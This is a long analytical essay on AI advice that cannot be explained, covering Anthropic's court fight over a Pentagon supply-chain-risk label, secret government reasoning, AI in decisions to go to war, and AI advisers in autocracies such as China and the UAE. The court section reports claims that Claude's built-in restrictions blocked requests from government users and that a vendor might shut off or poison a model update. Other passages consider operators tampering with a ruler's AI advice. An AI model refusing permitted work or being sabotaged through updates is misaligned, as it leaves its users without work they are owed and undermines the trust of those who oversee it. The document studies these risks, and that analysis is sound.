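An under secretary set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on the next business day. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official. In March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he had dropped this argument, and the government came to rely on the danger that Anthropic might poison a future update. Yet the day after the designation became final, he had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

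Lin applied the *State Farm* test and the census ruling. She found the Pentagon's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence, and thought they looked like a pretext. The statute also required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical notices that discussed none. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but a designation without an "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage could not stand even under "maximum deference". She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process.

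An unexplained warning of sabotage from an AI adviser would probably not have provided an articulable basis. The memo's date also counted against Hegseth because it suggested that his staff looked for reasons only after he had decided.

A second court reached the opposite result. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under another law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges thought the president and the secretary should decide how to balance the risks. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they also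 took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked for a further hearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

The two laws differ, so the rulings do not strictly contradict each other. But judges who looked at much the same dispute disagreed about how far to question the secretary's judgment.

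Anthropic also had advantages that opponents of a military strike would lack. It was an American company that stood to lose billions of dollars, so it could sue. A statute specified which reasons the secretary had to give, and to whom. The government filed its whole record publicly, so secrecy was no obstacle. The president was not a party to the case, and Lin could only stop agencies from carrying out his order. She also had six months to decide, and a preliminary order blocked the designation for most of that time. If the government were warned of an attack in three days, a judge could not postpone the attack to allow more time for a decision.

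### Reasons on a secret file

Officials often write down their reasons even when they expect no outsider to read them. The New York Times reported in 2015 that four government lawyers wrote five secret memos shortly before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. They wanted to be able to prove that they had not invented their legal reasons after the raid.

In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2019) argues that giving reasons in secret has some of the benefits of public justification. She finds that officials write secret reasons for several audiences, including the people who carry out the decision, future administrations, foreign allies and an imagined public. Having to satisfy these readers can improve decisions and restrain officials, though she calls the check modest.

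The president would have to satisfy some of these readers before bombing the missile sites. A lawyer would ask why the government believed an attack was imminent, and a general would ask what the bombing was supposed to achieve. Both could see classified material. If the adviser had relied on intercepted messages, the president could show them to the lawyer and the general, which the cattle minister could not do with the farmers. But if nobody could follow the adviser's reasoning, their security clearances would not help.

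People who review reasons in secret may also accept bad ones. In 2002 a secret Justice Department memo advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The small group of officials who could read the memo let it stand for nearly two years. The department withdrew it in 2004, soon after the press published it.

Deeks is more pessimistic in her later work, Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. She describes national security decision-making as a black box, because classification hides it from the public and makes it hard for Congress and the courts to supervise. An opaque AI adds a second black box inside the first, so even the officials cannot fully understand how they make a decision. This weakens her earlier argument, since secret reasons discipline officials only if someone with access can assess them.

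*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book in which Deeks develops this idea. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that an important intelligence report relied on AI, so they would not think to ask about it.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, based partly on the law that requires presidents to report covert operations. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the covert operations law is a suitable model. Covert operations are separate events, while a military AI system may run continuously and produce a great many outputs, and members of Congress may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. Such a law would better suit an AI adviser that answers particular questions. Congress could, for instance,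 require a report whenever a president used force on an AI's advice and against the judgment of the intelligence agencies.

### Allies, legislatures and the United Nations

Governments often need their allies' bases, ships or votes, so allies can ask for reasons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy sent the former secretary of state Dean Acheson to Paris with aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites. Charles de Gaulle trusted the source enough to promise his support before looking at the photographs, but he could have checked them first. An envoy who brought only an AI's warning would have to rely entirely on that kind of trust.

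Such trust is easy to lose. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Ten years later David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria. He published an assessment by his intelligence chiefs that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to have carried out a chemical attack. Members voted against him by 285 to 272. The law did not require him to ask them, and in 2018 Theresa May joined air strikes on Syria without a vote first.

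The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires American presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, explaining the circumstances and their legal authority. But the report may come after the attack, and the president can classify it, as President Trump did after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020.

The United Nations Charter requires states that use force in self-defence to inform the Security Council immediately. Their letters are often short and assert facts without proving them. The president could write that an attack on the naval base had been imminent without disclosing that this claim rested only on an AI's assessment.

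Inquiries can check such statements against secret evidence, but they come late. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion. It had access to the secret intelligence, compared it with what ministers had told the public, and concluded that the government had presented its judgments about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. If the intelligence had been an AI's unexplained warning, an inquiry could have checked whether ministers reported it accurately, but not whether the warning was a sound conclusion from the evidence.

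### AI and the decision to go to war

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a collection of 13 articles on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. They expect this to happen in two ways. Automated defences might start a war by reacting to an apparent attack before anyone can intervene, or leaders might make the decision themselves using AI predictions and recommendations.

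The project examines four problems. AI may respond to threats in ways that an adversary does not expect from human leaders, which could undermine deterrence. People may defer to machines and lose their own expertise. AI may disrupt the organisations that use it. The fourth problem, opacity, is the most closely related to public justification. Other countries and a state's own citizens expect the state to justify going to war, and Erskine and Miller point out that even Russia in Ukraine and Israel in Gaza have tried to. A state that followed an opaque system might be unable to explain or defend its decision, or even fully understand it. Erskine and Miller think this could damage the decision's legitimacy and make it hard to hold anyone responsible if the war proved illegal or unjust.

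Governments are expected to justify a war publicly, but failing to do so rarely stops one. In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia continued the war. A government that wants to attack can usually find a grievance or threat that people will understand. A president acting on unexplainable AI advice could cite the hostile state's real past attacks, missile tests and leaders' speeches, even if they were not the reason for the attack. Opaque advice may therefore lead to misleading justifications for war more often than to missing ones. Courts might expose a pretext in a census case, but they would probably never hear a case about the reasons for a war.

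*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the project's policy report by Erskine, includes advice from Deeks on mistaken uses of force caused by AI. She thinks the state would probably have broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or it had another recognised excuse. A president who bombed the missile sites in error would have to argue that a reasonable government would have believed the adviser. The adviser's record would support this argument, but the intelligence agencies' doubts would count against it.

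Sarah Logan, another contributor, worries about later accountability. Governments that debate going to war leave records of meetings and other documents, which investigators can use if the war turns out to be unjust. AI could replace part of that debate with something nobody can reconstruct. According to Erskine and Miller, Logan suggests borrowing from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, not making models more transparent. Investigators could then assign responsibility without internal records or certainty about what happened.

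Nuclear weapons leave the least room for anyone to demand reasons, because an American president alone can order their use. Several governments have promised that humans will continue to make such decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in November 2024. Erskine and Miller doubt that the promise is enough, because a president might formally make the decision but in practice only endorse an AI recommendation that he or she could neither understand nor check. Each of the 18 American intelligence organisations may also build its own AI systems, so the president could receive conflicting recommendations during a crisis.

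Erskine and Miller limit themselves to existing technology. They argue that language models only imitate reasoning and judgment, and that leaders who forget this will trust them too much. A superhuman adviser with a proven record would weaken that objection but make the problem of opacity worse, because leaders would have better grounds for following advice they could not explain.

### Commanders and advice they cannot follow

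Military officers may have to act on an AI's plan without time to study it. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares their position with General William Sherman's in the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses Grant planned to capture Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line. Sherman thought the plan was reckless because it broke the military rules of the time, but he followed orders and Vicksburg fell.

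Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an army officer, expect AI to propose plans that seem wrong to experienced commanders. They argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. They cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. A commander who rejects such advice may lose to an enemy who accepts it. Asking the AI for an explanation might only produce a comforting story, like the one parents tell about Santa Claus.

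The Vicksburg comparison is weaker than it looks, because Sherman understood the plan he disagreed with. In his memoirs Grant recalls explaining to Sherman that the northern public was losing heart and that pulling back to a safer base would look like a retreat. Sherman could weigh that argument, and he knew Grant well. A commander who received an opaque plan would have no argument to weigh and no personal knowledge of its source. Grant's gamble also succeeded, while many other generals who ignored their supply lines lost their armies.

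Hill and Blair propose that commanders place more trust in a plan when several independently developed AI systems agree on it. They borrow the idea from artillery, where crews fire only if separate calculations of where to aim closely match. When the AI systems disagree, people investigate, because the disagreement may reveal bad data or a hidden bias.

This works well only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³) and all three are wrong in 0.1% (0.1³), so a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times. Suppose instead that the AIs share a flaw, such as the same misleading data, that makes all of them wrong together in 5% of cases. Each AI is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but a unanimous answer is now wrong about once in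 17 times. A commander who saw only the agreement could not tell whether the AIs shared such a flaw.

Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, which would help. But companies often train their models on much of the same public text, and an enemy who planted false information could mislead all the models. A commander could look for shared errors by comparing the systems' past mistakes, if there were enough to compare.

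Requiring AIs to agree could also filter out the most valuable advice. If only the best of three AIs noticed an opportunity like Grant's, the other two would disagree, and the plan would go to human officers who could not understand it either.

Hill and Blair cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, that simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders in the simulation hesitated to act on the AI's recommendations and took time to question its logic. Hill and Blair see this as a dangerous delay, but leaders may need to question advice carefully in a crisis between nuclear powers. People in a simulation also have little time to learn how reliable a system is, so they may be more hesitant than leaders who have used one for years.

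Paul Lushenko, an army officer and researcher, surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a product or policy at once to find out which affect people's opinions. According to the summary in Erskine's policy report, the officers generally trusted AI. They trusted it more if its use was non-lethal, if it was very precise and if people supervised it. They also cared whether the AI protected civilians and soldiers, whether it helped the mission succeed, and whether there was regulation, particularly at the international level.

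None of these features concerns whether officers can follow the AI's reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about unexplainable advice. They suggest that many officers would accept evidence of reliability and outside supervision as grounds for trust. But the officers were mid-career or senior Americans answering a survey, and they might react differently if an AI recommended sending their own soldiers into a trap.

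### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 has led to demands for reasons after the fact. Palantir's Maven, a military system with AI features, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Press reports citing American officials have pointed to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

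Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, since Lin, ruling in a different dispute, treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models.

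These accounts could all be true. Somebody may have left old information in a database, the software may have processed it as intended, and an officer may have approved the target without checking. An investigator could test whether the intelligence was outdated without understanding any AI model, by looking up when analysts last updated the file on the building.

It would be harder to show that officers relied too much on AI. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have chosen many of them weeks earlier, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school. An investigator would need to know who reviewed the target, what the system showed them and whether they ever rejected its suggestions. The Pentagon is best placed to answer these questions, but by November 26, almost nine months after the war began, it had not released its findings.

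## Autocracies and advice that needs no public defence

The Pentagon can hold back its findings about Minab for a while, but reporters and members of Congress will keep asking for them. In a country without independent courts, opposition parties or a free press, hardly anyone could ask the government for such findings, so it might get far more use out of advice it cannot explain.

### The autocrat's apparent advantage

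Suppose the cattle minister's AI adviser worked for an autocrat instead. The autocrat could read its recommendation in the morning and have soldiers in both counties by nightfall. No farmer could get a judge to suspend the order, and no parliament could withhold the money for compensation, which he might not pay anyway. State television could call the operation a routine health check and not mention the AI.

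He would also have no election to lose. In the earlier voting example, the policy everyone expected had a 70% chance of being best. An autocrat who cared only about choosing the better policy should take the surprising one if it is recommended by any adviser that is right more than 70% of the time.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more because nobody oversees how they use it. Other writers think autocracies also have an advantage in building AI. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* points out that companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may train models on anonymised hospital records, and that Chinese companies with government contracts can access huge stores of public data. Both governments also invest heavily in AI and enforce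 privacy law loosely. This might give an autocrat better AI advice in some fields. But much of the Chinese demand is for facial recognition, which is of little use for advice on matters such as cattle disease or interest rates.

### The people who can remove a ruler

Most autocrats answer to somebody. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader to account for foreign policy. She developed the idea in her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She calls a regime a machine if civilian elites can remove a civilian leader, as in the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, and a junta if officers can remove a military one, as in Argentina in the early 1980s. If nobody can easily remove the leader, she calls a civilian ruler, such as Stalin or Saddam Hussein, a boss and a military ruler a strongman.

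Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, review the book and summarise its results. Machines start military disputes no more often than democracies do, and win as often. Bosses and strongmen start more disputes and lose more of them, yet they are far more likely to stay in power after a defeat. Juntas start more disputes than machines but are not significantly more likely to lose wars. (That may have little to do with officers' attitudes, since armies tend to take power in countries that already face threats on their borders.)

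A ruling committee that can dismiss the leader is a forum in Bovens's sense, even though it meets in private. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, soon condemned "hare-brained scheming". A Soviet leader who wanted to slaughter the cattle of two provinces on the advice of an opaque AI would have had to persuade such colleagues, including rivals for his position. His only evidence would have been the AI's record.

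An autocrat might even be more cautious than an elected minister. Hein Goemans, another reviewer of the book, argues that leaders weigh both the risk of losing office and what would happen to them afterwards. A deposed autocrat may be imprisoned or shot, while a minister who loses an election can return to private life.

The autocrat's advantage is greatest under personal rule, where few people can demand reasons. Such regimes also lose the most wars in Weeks's data.

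Her categories have gaps. Downes objects that she assumes civilians control the army in machines. If they do not, the generals are a second audience and may push the leader towards war or start one themselves. He discusses imperial Japan, Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II and Egypt before the Six-Day War. Such a leader might have to satisfy generals who had their own AI adviser. Alex Weisiger notes that the Persian Gulf monarchies do not fit her categories easily, and that communist ideology might explain some of the results.

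Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine. That label has become harder to defend since Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. If power in Beijing has become more personal, fewer people there can make the leader explain himself.

An autocrat still needs other people to carry out his orders. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI may show an autocrat a great deal but cannot enforce anything, and that the people who enforce his orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian is writing about repression, but soldiers from farming families might be just as slow to shoot healthy cattle. The autocrat can threaten them instead of persuading them, but then he has to pay somebody to watch them.

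### Loyal advisers and competent ones

Autocrats often choose worse advisers than they could have. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and their Viziers* that this is because competent advisers are better at judging when to betray them. A vizier, the ruler's chief minister, is well placed to help a plot succeed, and a competent vizier can tell a dangerous plotter from a hopeless one. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal people.

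As an invented example, suppose one plot in five would succeed with the vizier's help. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to the vizier, joining a failed one is worth −10, and reporting a plot is worth 0, whether or not it would succeed. A vizier who cannot tell plots apart would lose 6 on average by joining (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10), and so reports them all. A vizier who can always tell them apart joins every plot that will succeed. Between these extremes, viziers become dangerous once they judge more than 80% of plots correctly.

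The ruler could threaten a harsher punishment. If the penalty for joining a failed plot were 30 instead of 10, only viziers who judged more than about 92% of plots correctly would be dangerous. But no threat deters a vizier who is certain of success, because the ruler has to survive to carry it out. Egorov and Sonin emphasise this limit on a dictator's use of rewards and punishments.

The paper is theoretical, and The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), written by one of the paper's authors, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work. Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues have since been building on it with a theory in which the right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place.

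An AI might seem to be the ideal adviser because it could be brilliant without threatening the ruler's power. Plotters cannot bribe it with money or a province, and it would not try to take the throne unless its goals were flawed.

But somebody has to build the machine, update it and type in the questions. Anyone with private access could ask it whether a coup would succeed. A mediocre operator would then know what only a brilliant vizier could have worked out, so the ruler could no longer protect himself by appointing mediocre advisers. In the example above, a machine that judged 95% of plots correctly would make its operator dangerous under either punishment.

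The operator could also tamper with the advice. If the ruler asked which generals were disloyal, the operator could make the machine name loyal ones. A ruler who received reasons might notice that they were false, but he cannot check a bare list of names. Tampering is a danger in democracies too, but there opposition parties, courts and journalists have their own motives to look for it. An autocrat would have to appoint inspectors, who might also be disloyal.

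If an autocrat buys the AI system abroad, he must also trust a foreign company and the government that regulates it. The Pentagon worried that even an American company might sabotage its software through an update.

Frightened rulers already weaken their own armies for similar reasons. Downes lists the usual precautions, including replacing able officers with loyal but incompetent ones, setting up rival forces, forbidding neighbouring units to communicate and allowing hardly any realistic training. These make a coup less likely but also make the army worse at fighting. A ruler could treat an AI adviser the same way by withholding data about the army from it and letting very few people test it. He would be safer, but the advice would be less accurate, and he would have less of a track record to judge it by.

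A secure ruler would not need to go so far. Egorov and Sonin's theory therefore suggests that autocrats will differ greatly in how good an adviser they dare to use.

### False reports and missing criticism

An adviser also needs accurate information, which autocracies often lack. African swine fever, a disease that kills most of the pigs it infects, reached China in August 2018. By late 2019 the agriculture ministry had reported culling about 1.2 million pigs, but its own figures showed that the national herd had shrunk by about 40% in a year, or more than 100 million animals. Some farmers had sold their pigs early or stopped breeding, but unreported outbreaks probably explain much of the gap. Local governments had to pay part of the compensation for every culled pig, so they had a reason not to confirm cases. An AI adviser trained on the official reports might have predicted the most disease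 in the places where officials reported it most honestly.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that officials' errors depend on what their superiors want. Local officials play down trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerate it when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell AI to the government add to the problem by overstating its reliability. Because the AI's results look like hard data, leaders may trust them more than they would trust a nervous official.

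Officials can corrupt digital records as well. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, customers of several failing banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest over money the banks owed them, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. An AI that used those records to track the virus would have wrongly counted these customers as a cluster of cases.

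The adviser's track record could become just as unreliable. Once officials know that the ruler trusts the machine, they have a reason to report that it was right. A county chief who finds no sick cattle where the machine predicted them might report some anyway. The machine's record would then improve as officials became more afraid to contradict it.

Some information does not pass through officials. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with their brightness at night in satellite images, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. An AI adviser could use satellite images, electricity sales and shipping records in the same way, and might give a ruler a more accurate picture than his ministers do. This would help more with estimating harvests than with gauging public opinion, which does not show up in satellite images.

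Rulers have long had trouble learning what people think, because people who fear punishment keep quiet. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) says this is why some regimes run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the same problem affects AI, because the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say and do. He calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

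Censorship removes useful arguments too. In May 2022 the head of the World Health Organization said that China's policy of eliminating every Covid outbreak was not sustainable. Chinese censors quickly deleted his remarks from social media. A model trained on the remaining posts would have had plenty of praise for the policy to learn from and very little about how to end it.

Chinese rules also restrict AI models' output. Since August 2023, AI services offered to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and the models must refuse at least 95% of them. A model trained to meet these rules might give excellent advice on cattle disease but be useless to a leader who wanted to know whether his own policy had failed.

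These rules do not apply to systems that the public cannot use, so China's leaders could have a franker model built for themselves. Its engineers would still have to decide how frank to make it. They would risk punishment if it called the leader's favourite policy a disaster, and a more tactful model would avoid that risk. The leader could promise not to punish them, but the promise would only help if they believed him.

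### What Chinese rules require

Chinese officials have more legal duties to give reasons than one might expect in an autocracy. Zußner and Wang include China in their comparison of how different countries would treat Ms Tramp, the applicant for a kiosk licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an authority that refuses a licence to explain why and to tell the applicant how to appeal. In 2021 the high court of Zhejiang province ruled against a city bureau that had refused a licence to sell bottled gas. The bureau had stressed that gas is explosive and toxic, but it had not shown that this applicant failed to meet the legal conditions. The Supreme People's Court later published the case in its gazette, which suggests that it approved of the ruling.

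Ms Tramp could therefore demand to know which legal conditions she had failed to meet. If a program had decided alone, the authority could not defend the refusal in court with reasons an official wrote afterwards, a restriction similar to the *Chenery* rule in the United States. She could also insist on a new decision that involved a person. The authority could withhold the algorithm if it proved that the algorithm was a state secret, but in the Chinese contributor's view it would still have to explain in general terms how the program worked and which factors it used.

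These duties do not extend to the country's leaders. Chinese courts cannot hear challenges to regulations and other generally binding orders, or to acts of state such as defence and diplomacy. The Communist Party makes the most important decisions, and nobody can sue it over them. European governments at least have to defend national strategy to parliaments and voters. Chinese judges also work under the party's leadership, so these duties may have little effect when a case matters to a powerful official.

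Written explanations are still useful to China's central government in routine cases because they let it see whether a distant city bureau is following national law or extorting shopkeepers. This gives an autocrat a motive to restrict unexplainable AI at lower levels of government while using it freely at the top.

### Chinese judges, officers and local officials

Chinese courts use AI to find similar cases, suggest sentences and warn judges whose draft rulings depart from the usual pattern. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. That would make accepting the recommendation easier than rejecting it, as the Home Office's tool does for British caseworkers.

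In December 2022, however, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion saying that judges may decide whether to use AI tools and may stop at any time. It also says that AI may never replace judges, no matter how advanced it becomes, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. This is hard to reconcile with a general duty to explain disagreement with the AI. But individual courts may still expect an explanation when a ruling sets off a warning, and a judge whose promotion depends on having few unusual rulings may follow the AI even if no rule requires an explanation.

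A warning system like this promotes consistency, but it also serves the party by letting senior officials notice unusual rulings among millions of cases. Judges give their explanations to their superiors, and the people in the case might never learn that there was a warning.

Chinese military writers worry about opaque AI for practical reasons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles. The writers wanted the armed forces to use AI in command decisions, but they complained of poor data and vulnerable networks, and doubted that officers could trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow.

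None of this involves voters or judges. A commander who follows bad advice may lose the battle under any kind of government. Chinese officers also share command with political commissars, who represent the party, and important decisions go to a party committee within the unit. A commander who wanted to follow a strange plan would have to defend it to colleagues who could report him. The articles were published openly, so they may not reflect what the armed forces do in practice, but they show that a demand for explanations can come from inside an autocracy's own army.

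Local governments have adopted language models faster. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, dozens of cities and districts announced that they were using it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" that February, mainly to handle paperwork, sort residents' requests and check documents. The district made a human "guardian" responsible for each one.

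In October 2025 China's internet regulator and state planning agency published guidance on language models in government. They encouraged officials to use the models to support decisions as well as for office work, but said the models should only assist and warned that they can invent facts. So even a government that doesn't have to justify itself to voters wants a named person to blame when a machine is wrong. The guardian in Futian protects the district's leaders more than its residents, who cannot vote those leaders out.

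### The Emirates' AI adviser

The UAE has gone further than China in formally giving AI a place at the top of government. In April 2025 its Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI will track the laws' effects daily and regularly suggest changes. The government expects this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%.

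A month later, officials presented the plan to more than 120 government leaders and experts. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) says that the government will simulate a law's effects before issuing it, and that people will approve and issue the laws. That June, the prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory Cabinet member from January 2026, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports.

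The plans have since grown. In April 2026 the UAE renamed the ministerial council that reviews draft laws and policies before they reach the Cabinet, and made it responsible for expanding the government's use of AI (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*). On September 2 the Cabinet approved an AI adviser with 32 specialised assistants. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, reports that the assistants will analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, compare them with other countries' and make recommendations. They will also check whether ministries carry out the Cabinet's decisions. The official account adds that the system will follow principles of confidentiality (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, which has the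 same title as the April 2025 announcement).

An elected prime minister would find this much harder. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was criticised just for asking chatbots for second opinions. The UAE's rulers face no national election that could remove them. A limited electorate chooses half the members of the Federal National Council, which can only advise on laws. The rulers could adopt an AI's draft within weeks without telling anyone which parts the AI wrote.

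Yet the government has promised ministers analysis and forecasts, so they should usually have more to discuss than a bare recommendation. The government also has reason to explain itself to foreign residents and investors. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they and their companies can leave. At the September meeting the prime minister described trust as an asset that the country had built over decades through its laws, infrastructure and reputation. A bank might move to Singapore if its licence rules changed every few weeks and nobody could explain why. The UAE can ignore a single farmer's complaint more easily than a large investor's.

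So far these are mostly plans and targets. They show that an autocracy can bring AI advice into its Cabinet quickly, but not yet that doing so improves its decisions.

### Whether answerable leaders choose better wars

War offers some evidence on whether having to justify decisions improves them. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) counted who had won wars since 1816. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started (93%), while dictatorships won about 60% of theirs. When attacked, democracies won 63% of the time and dictatorships 34%.

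Reiter and Stam argue that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully than autocrats do. In their account, elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they start only wars they are confident of winning, and open debate helps them identify those wars. Reiter and Stam also argue that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. If open debate does help leaders judge their chances, an autocrat who avoids it loses a chance to discover mistakes.

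Michael Desch objected in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that many of these wars are a poor test. Some of the winning democracies were far stronger than their enemies, had autocratic allies or had much more at stake. He argued that the type of government hardly matters once one accounts for these advantages.

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes reworked Reiter and Stam's figures. They had sorted countries into those that started a war and those that were its targets, so countries that joined later counted as targets, and they had left out draws. When Downes separated the late joiners and included draws, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam defended their method in a published reply. Downes also described how President Lyndon Johnson sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts about victory, because he feared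 that losing South Vietnam would wreck his programme at home. Having to face voters pushed Johnson into a war he might otherwise have avoided.

The 93% figure is therefore fragile, because it depends on 15 wars and on disputed decisions about how to count them. Weeks's results are more informative. They show that machine regimes win as often as democracies, although they hold no free public debate. This suggests that having somebody who can remove the leader after a disaster may matter more than whether the public hears his reasons.

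A personal ruler lacks that check, and is free to ignore good advice as well as to follow bad advice. In June 1941, days before Germany invaded, Soviet intelligence sent Stalin a warning from a source in the German air force headquarters. He wrote an obscene note on it calling the source a "disinformer", and nobody could make him explain why. An AI adviser with an excellent record might have persuaded him where human spies could not, but he might also have suspected that its operators were working for the British.

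### Doubts about autocracies in 2026

Researchers have recently expressed doubt that AI gives autocracies a general advantage, although most of their evidence is about controlling people. Carrozza and colleagues note that recorded protests in China have continued to rise despite its vast digital surveillance system. They think AI does more for governments that are becoming autocratic, which can now buy systems they could not have built themselves.

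Anastasopoulos and Lian add an arithmetical argument. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this trade-off. That is true, but better AI can make it much less severe. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people.

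The same arithmetic applies to some of the advice an autocrat would most want. If five of his 5,000 officers were plotting, an adviser that identified plotters with 99% accuracy would also name about 50 innocent officers. Purging them all would weaken the army and might give the survivors a reason to plot. The cattle minister's problem is easier because vets can often test a herd for disease, while there is no similar test for disloyalty.

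People also change their behaviour once they know what a system is looking for. They use new slang or leave their phones at home, so last month's data no longer predicts well what they will do. A virus does not respond to surveillance in this way, but some farmers do respond, by hiding sick animals. This evidence therefore applies strongly to advice about whom to trust or how the public will react, and only weakly to advice about weather, engineering or disease where officials report honestly.

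Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022 people in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the restrictions. The leaders had not needed anyone's approval to continue the policy. But they also had no regular way of finding out that people would no longer put up with it, and voters and a free press might have told them earlier.

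### When the advice is good and when it is bad

Whether a ruler benefits from not having to justify his decisions therefore depends largely on how good the advice is. In the example with a 70% chance that the expected policy is best, a ruler who always followed an adviser with 95% accuracy would choose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 70% if he never listened. He could also act at once, which matters a great deal in an epidemic. But if false reports had reduced the adviser's real accuracy to 60%, the ruler would do worse by following it than by ignoring it. He might not find out, because the officials who made the false reports would also report the results.

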